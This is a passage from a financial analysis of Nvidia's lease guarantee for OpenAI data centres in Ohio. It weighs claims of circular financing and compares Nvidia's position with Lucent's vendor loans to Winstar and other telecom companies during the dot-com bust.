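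Nvidia's gains on its shares in other companies also added $23.7 billion to its reported profit in the half-year to July, or 17% of its profit before tax. If Nvidia supports an AI company it partly owns, and investors value that company more highly as a result, Nvidia reports a gain from its own support. Critics of circular financing are right to treat that part of its profit with caution. The Ohio guarantee hasn't directly produced any such gain, although it may raise the value of Nvidia's stakes in OpenAI and SB Energy.

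### Nvidia's reply

In a blog post on the day of the signing, Nvidia denied that the deal was circular financing, saying "OpenAI will pay the lease." It added that another tenant could take over the capacity if OpenAI stopped using it.

Nvidia's reply about rent correctly answers the narrow claim about sales. Under the guarantee, Nvidia gives OpenAI no money while OpenAI pays its bills, and any money Nvidia eventually pays goes to the landlord, so OpenAI can't spend the guarantee on chips. The word "circular" fits an equity investment better than it fits the guarantee.

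But OpenAI plans to pay the rent partly with new capital from investors, and Nvidia is one of its investors. Nvidia's $30 billion stake cost about as much as three years' rent on the nine buildings. OpenAI is losing money so quickly that it will probably have spent the $30 billion before the first lease begins. If Nvidia invests again in 2029, though, it could help pay the rent it has guaranteed.

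Nvidia's argument about another tenant addresses the claim about risk, but it is convincing only if OpenAI fails alone.

Neither reply addresses whether OpenAI would buy these chips without Nvidia's help, which matters most for judging demand. SB Energy wouldn't have signed the lease without the guarantee. OpenAI might have found space elsewhere, or filled the Ohio buildings with chips from AMD or Broadcom. The guarantee can be a sensible way to win business, but the expected sales in Ohio may not be independent evidence of demand for Nvidia's chips.

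### The comparison with Lucent

The usual cautionary example of supplier financing is Lucent, an American maker of telephone and internet equipment. During the late-1990s boom, it lent money to new telecom companies so they could buy its products. By September 2000 it had committed about $8.1 billion in loans and guarantees, roughly a quarter of its annual revenue.

One of Lucent's borrowers was Winstar, which delivered phone and internet service to businesses through rooftop antennas. In 1998 Lucent agreed to lend Winstar up to $2 billion to build its network. Winstar filed for bankruptcy in April 2001, after Lucent refused to advance more money. It owed Lucent roughly $700 million. A buyer paid only $42.5 million for Winstar's main assets that December. Other borrowers failed too, and Lucent set aside about $3.5 billion for bad debts over its 2001 and 2002 fiscal years.

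Lucent's net losses in those two years came to about $28 billion, so bad debts explain only around an eighth of them. Its revenue fell by more than half between 2000 and 2002, and it had to write off assets and pay for mass layoffs. The loans had helped make its earlier sales look stronger than they were. Nvidia would probably also lose more from a collapse in chip sales than from its guarantees.

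Nvidia has promised about as much relative to its revenue as Lucent did. Its $118 billion of guarantees equals 28% of the roughly $424 billion of revenue it expects this fiscal year. But its guarantees are much smaller relative to its profit. Lucent's commitments were nearly seven times its fiscal 2000 net income of about $1.2 billion, while Nvidia earned $183 billion in the first nine months of its fiscal year, more than all its guarantees. That is the best reason to think Nvidia could survive losses that would have crippled Lucent.

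Lucent and Nvidia also backed different assets. Lucent's loans paid for its own equipment, which lost most of its value once the customer failed. Nvidia's guarantee supports buildings and power, and a grid connection stays useful even if OpenAI's chips become obsolete. Winstar's low sale price is still a warning that expensive assets can sell for very little when many similar companies fail together. Telecom networks also proved useful later, but that didn't help the lenders who had to sell in 2001.

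Lucent had used its power as a lender to make Winstar buy equipment before Winstar needed it, which helped Lucent meet its sales targets. After Winstar went bankrupt, courts treated Lucent as an insider and made it repay, with interest, $188 million it had received shortly before the bankruptcy. Nvidia's position in Ohio is less extreme, since the published terms don't let it set the size or timing of OpenAI's orders. But it has 20 years of exclusivity and a stake in both the tenant and the landlord, so it has reason to be careful about pressing OpenAI to upgrade.

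In November 2025, Nvidia told analysts in a memo that, unlike Lucent, it didn't rely on vendor financing to increase its revenue. By then it had disclosed a single guarantee of $860 million. The claim is harder to make now, and customers are also taking longer to pay. Tunguz calculated that the average time to pay rose from 45 to 60 days in the July quarter, leaving customers owing Nvidia $63 billion. Lucent lent to much weaker companies, though. Nvidia says it gives some customers up to a year to pay, but only for purchases backed by investment-grade credit.

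OpenAI still has to finance the chips for Ohio, and in July Nvidia was discussing how to help it raise up to $350 billion for them. If Nvidia lent that money or guaranteed the loans, it would be doing what Lucent did, and the collateral would be chips, which age much faster than a building.
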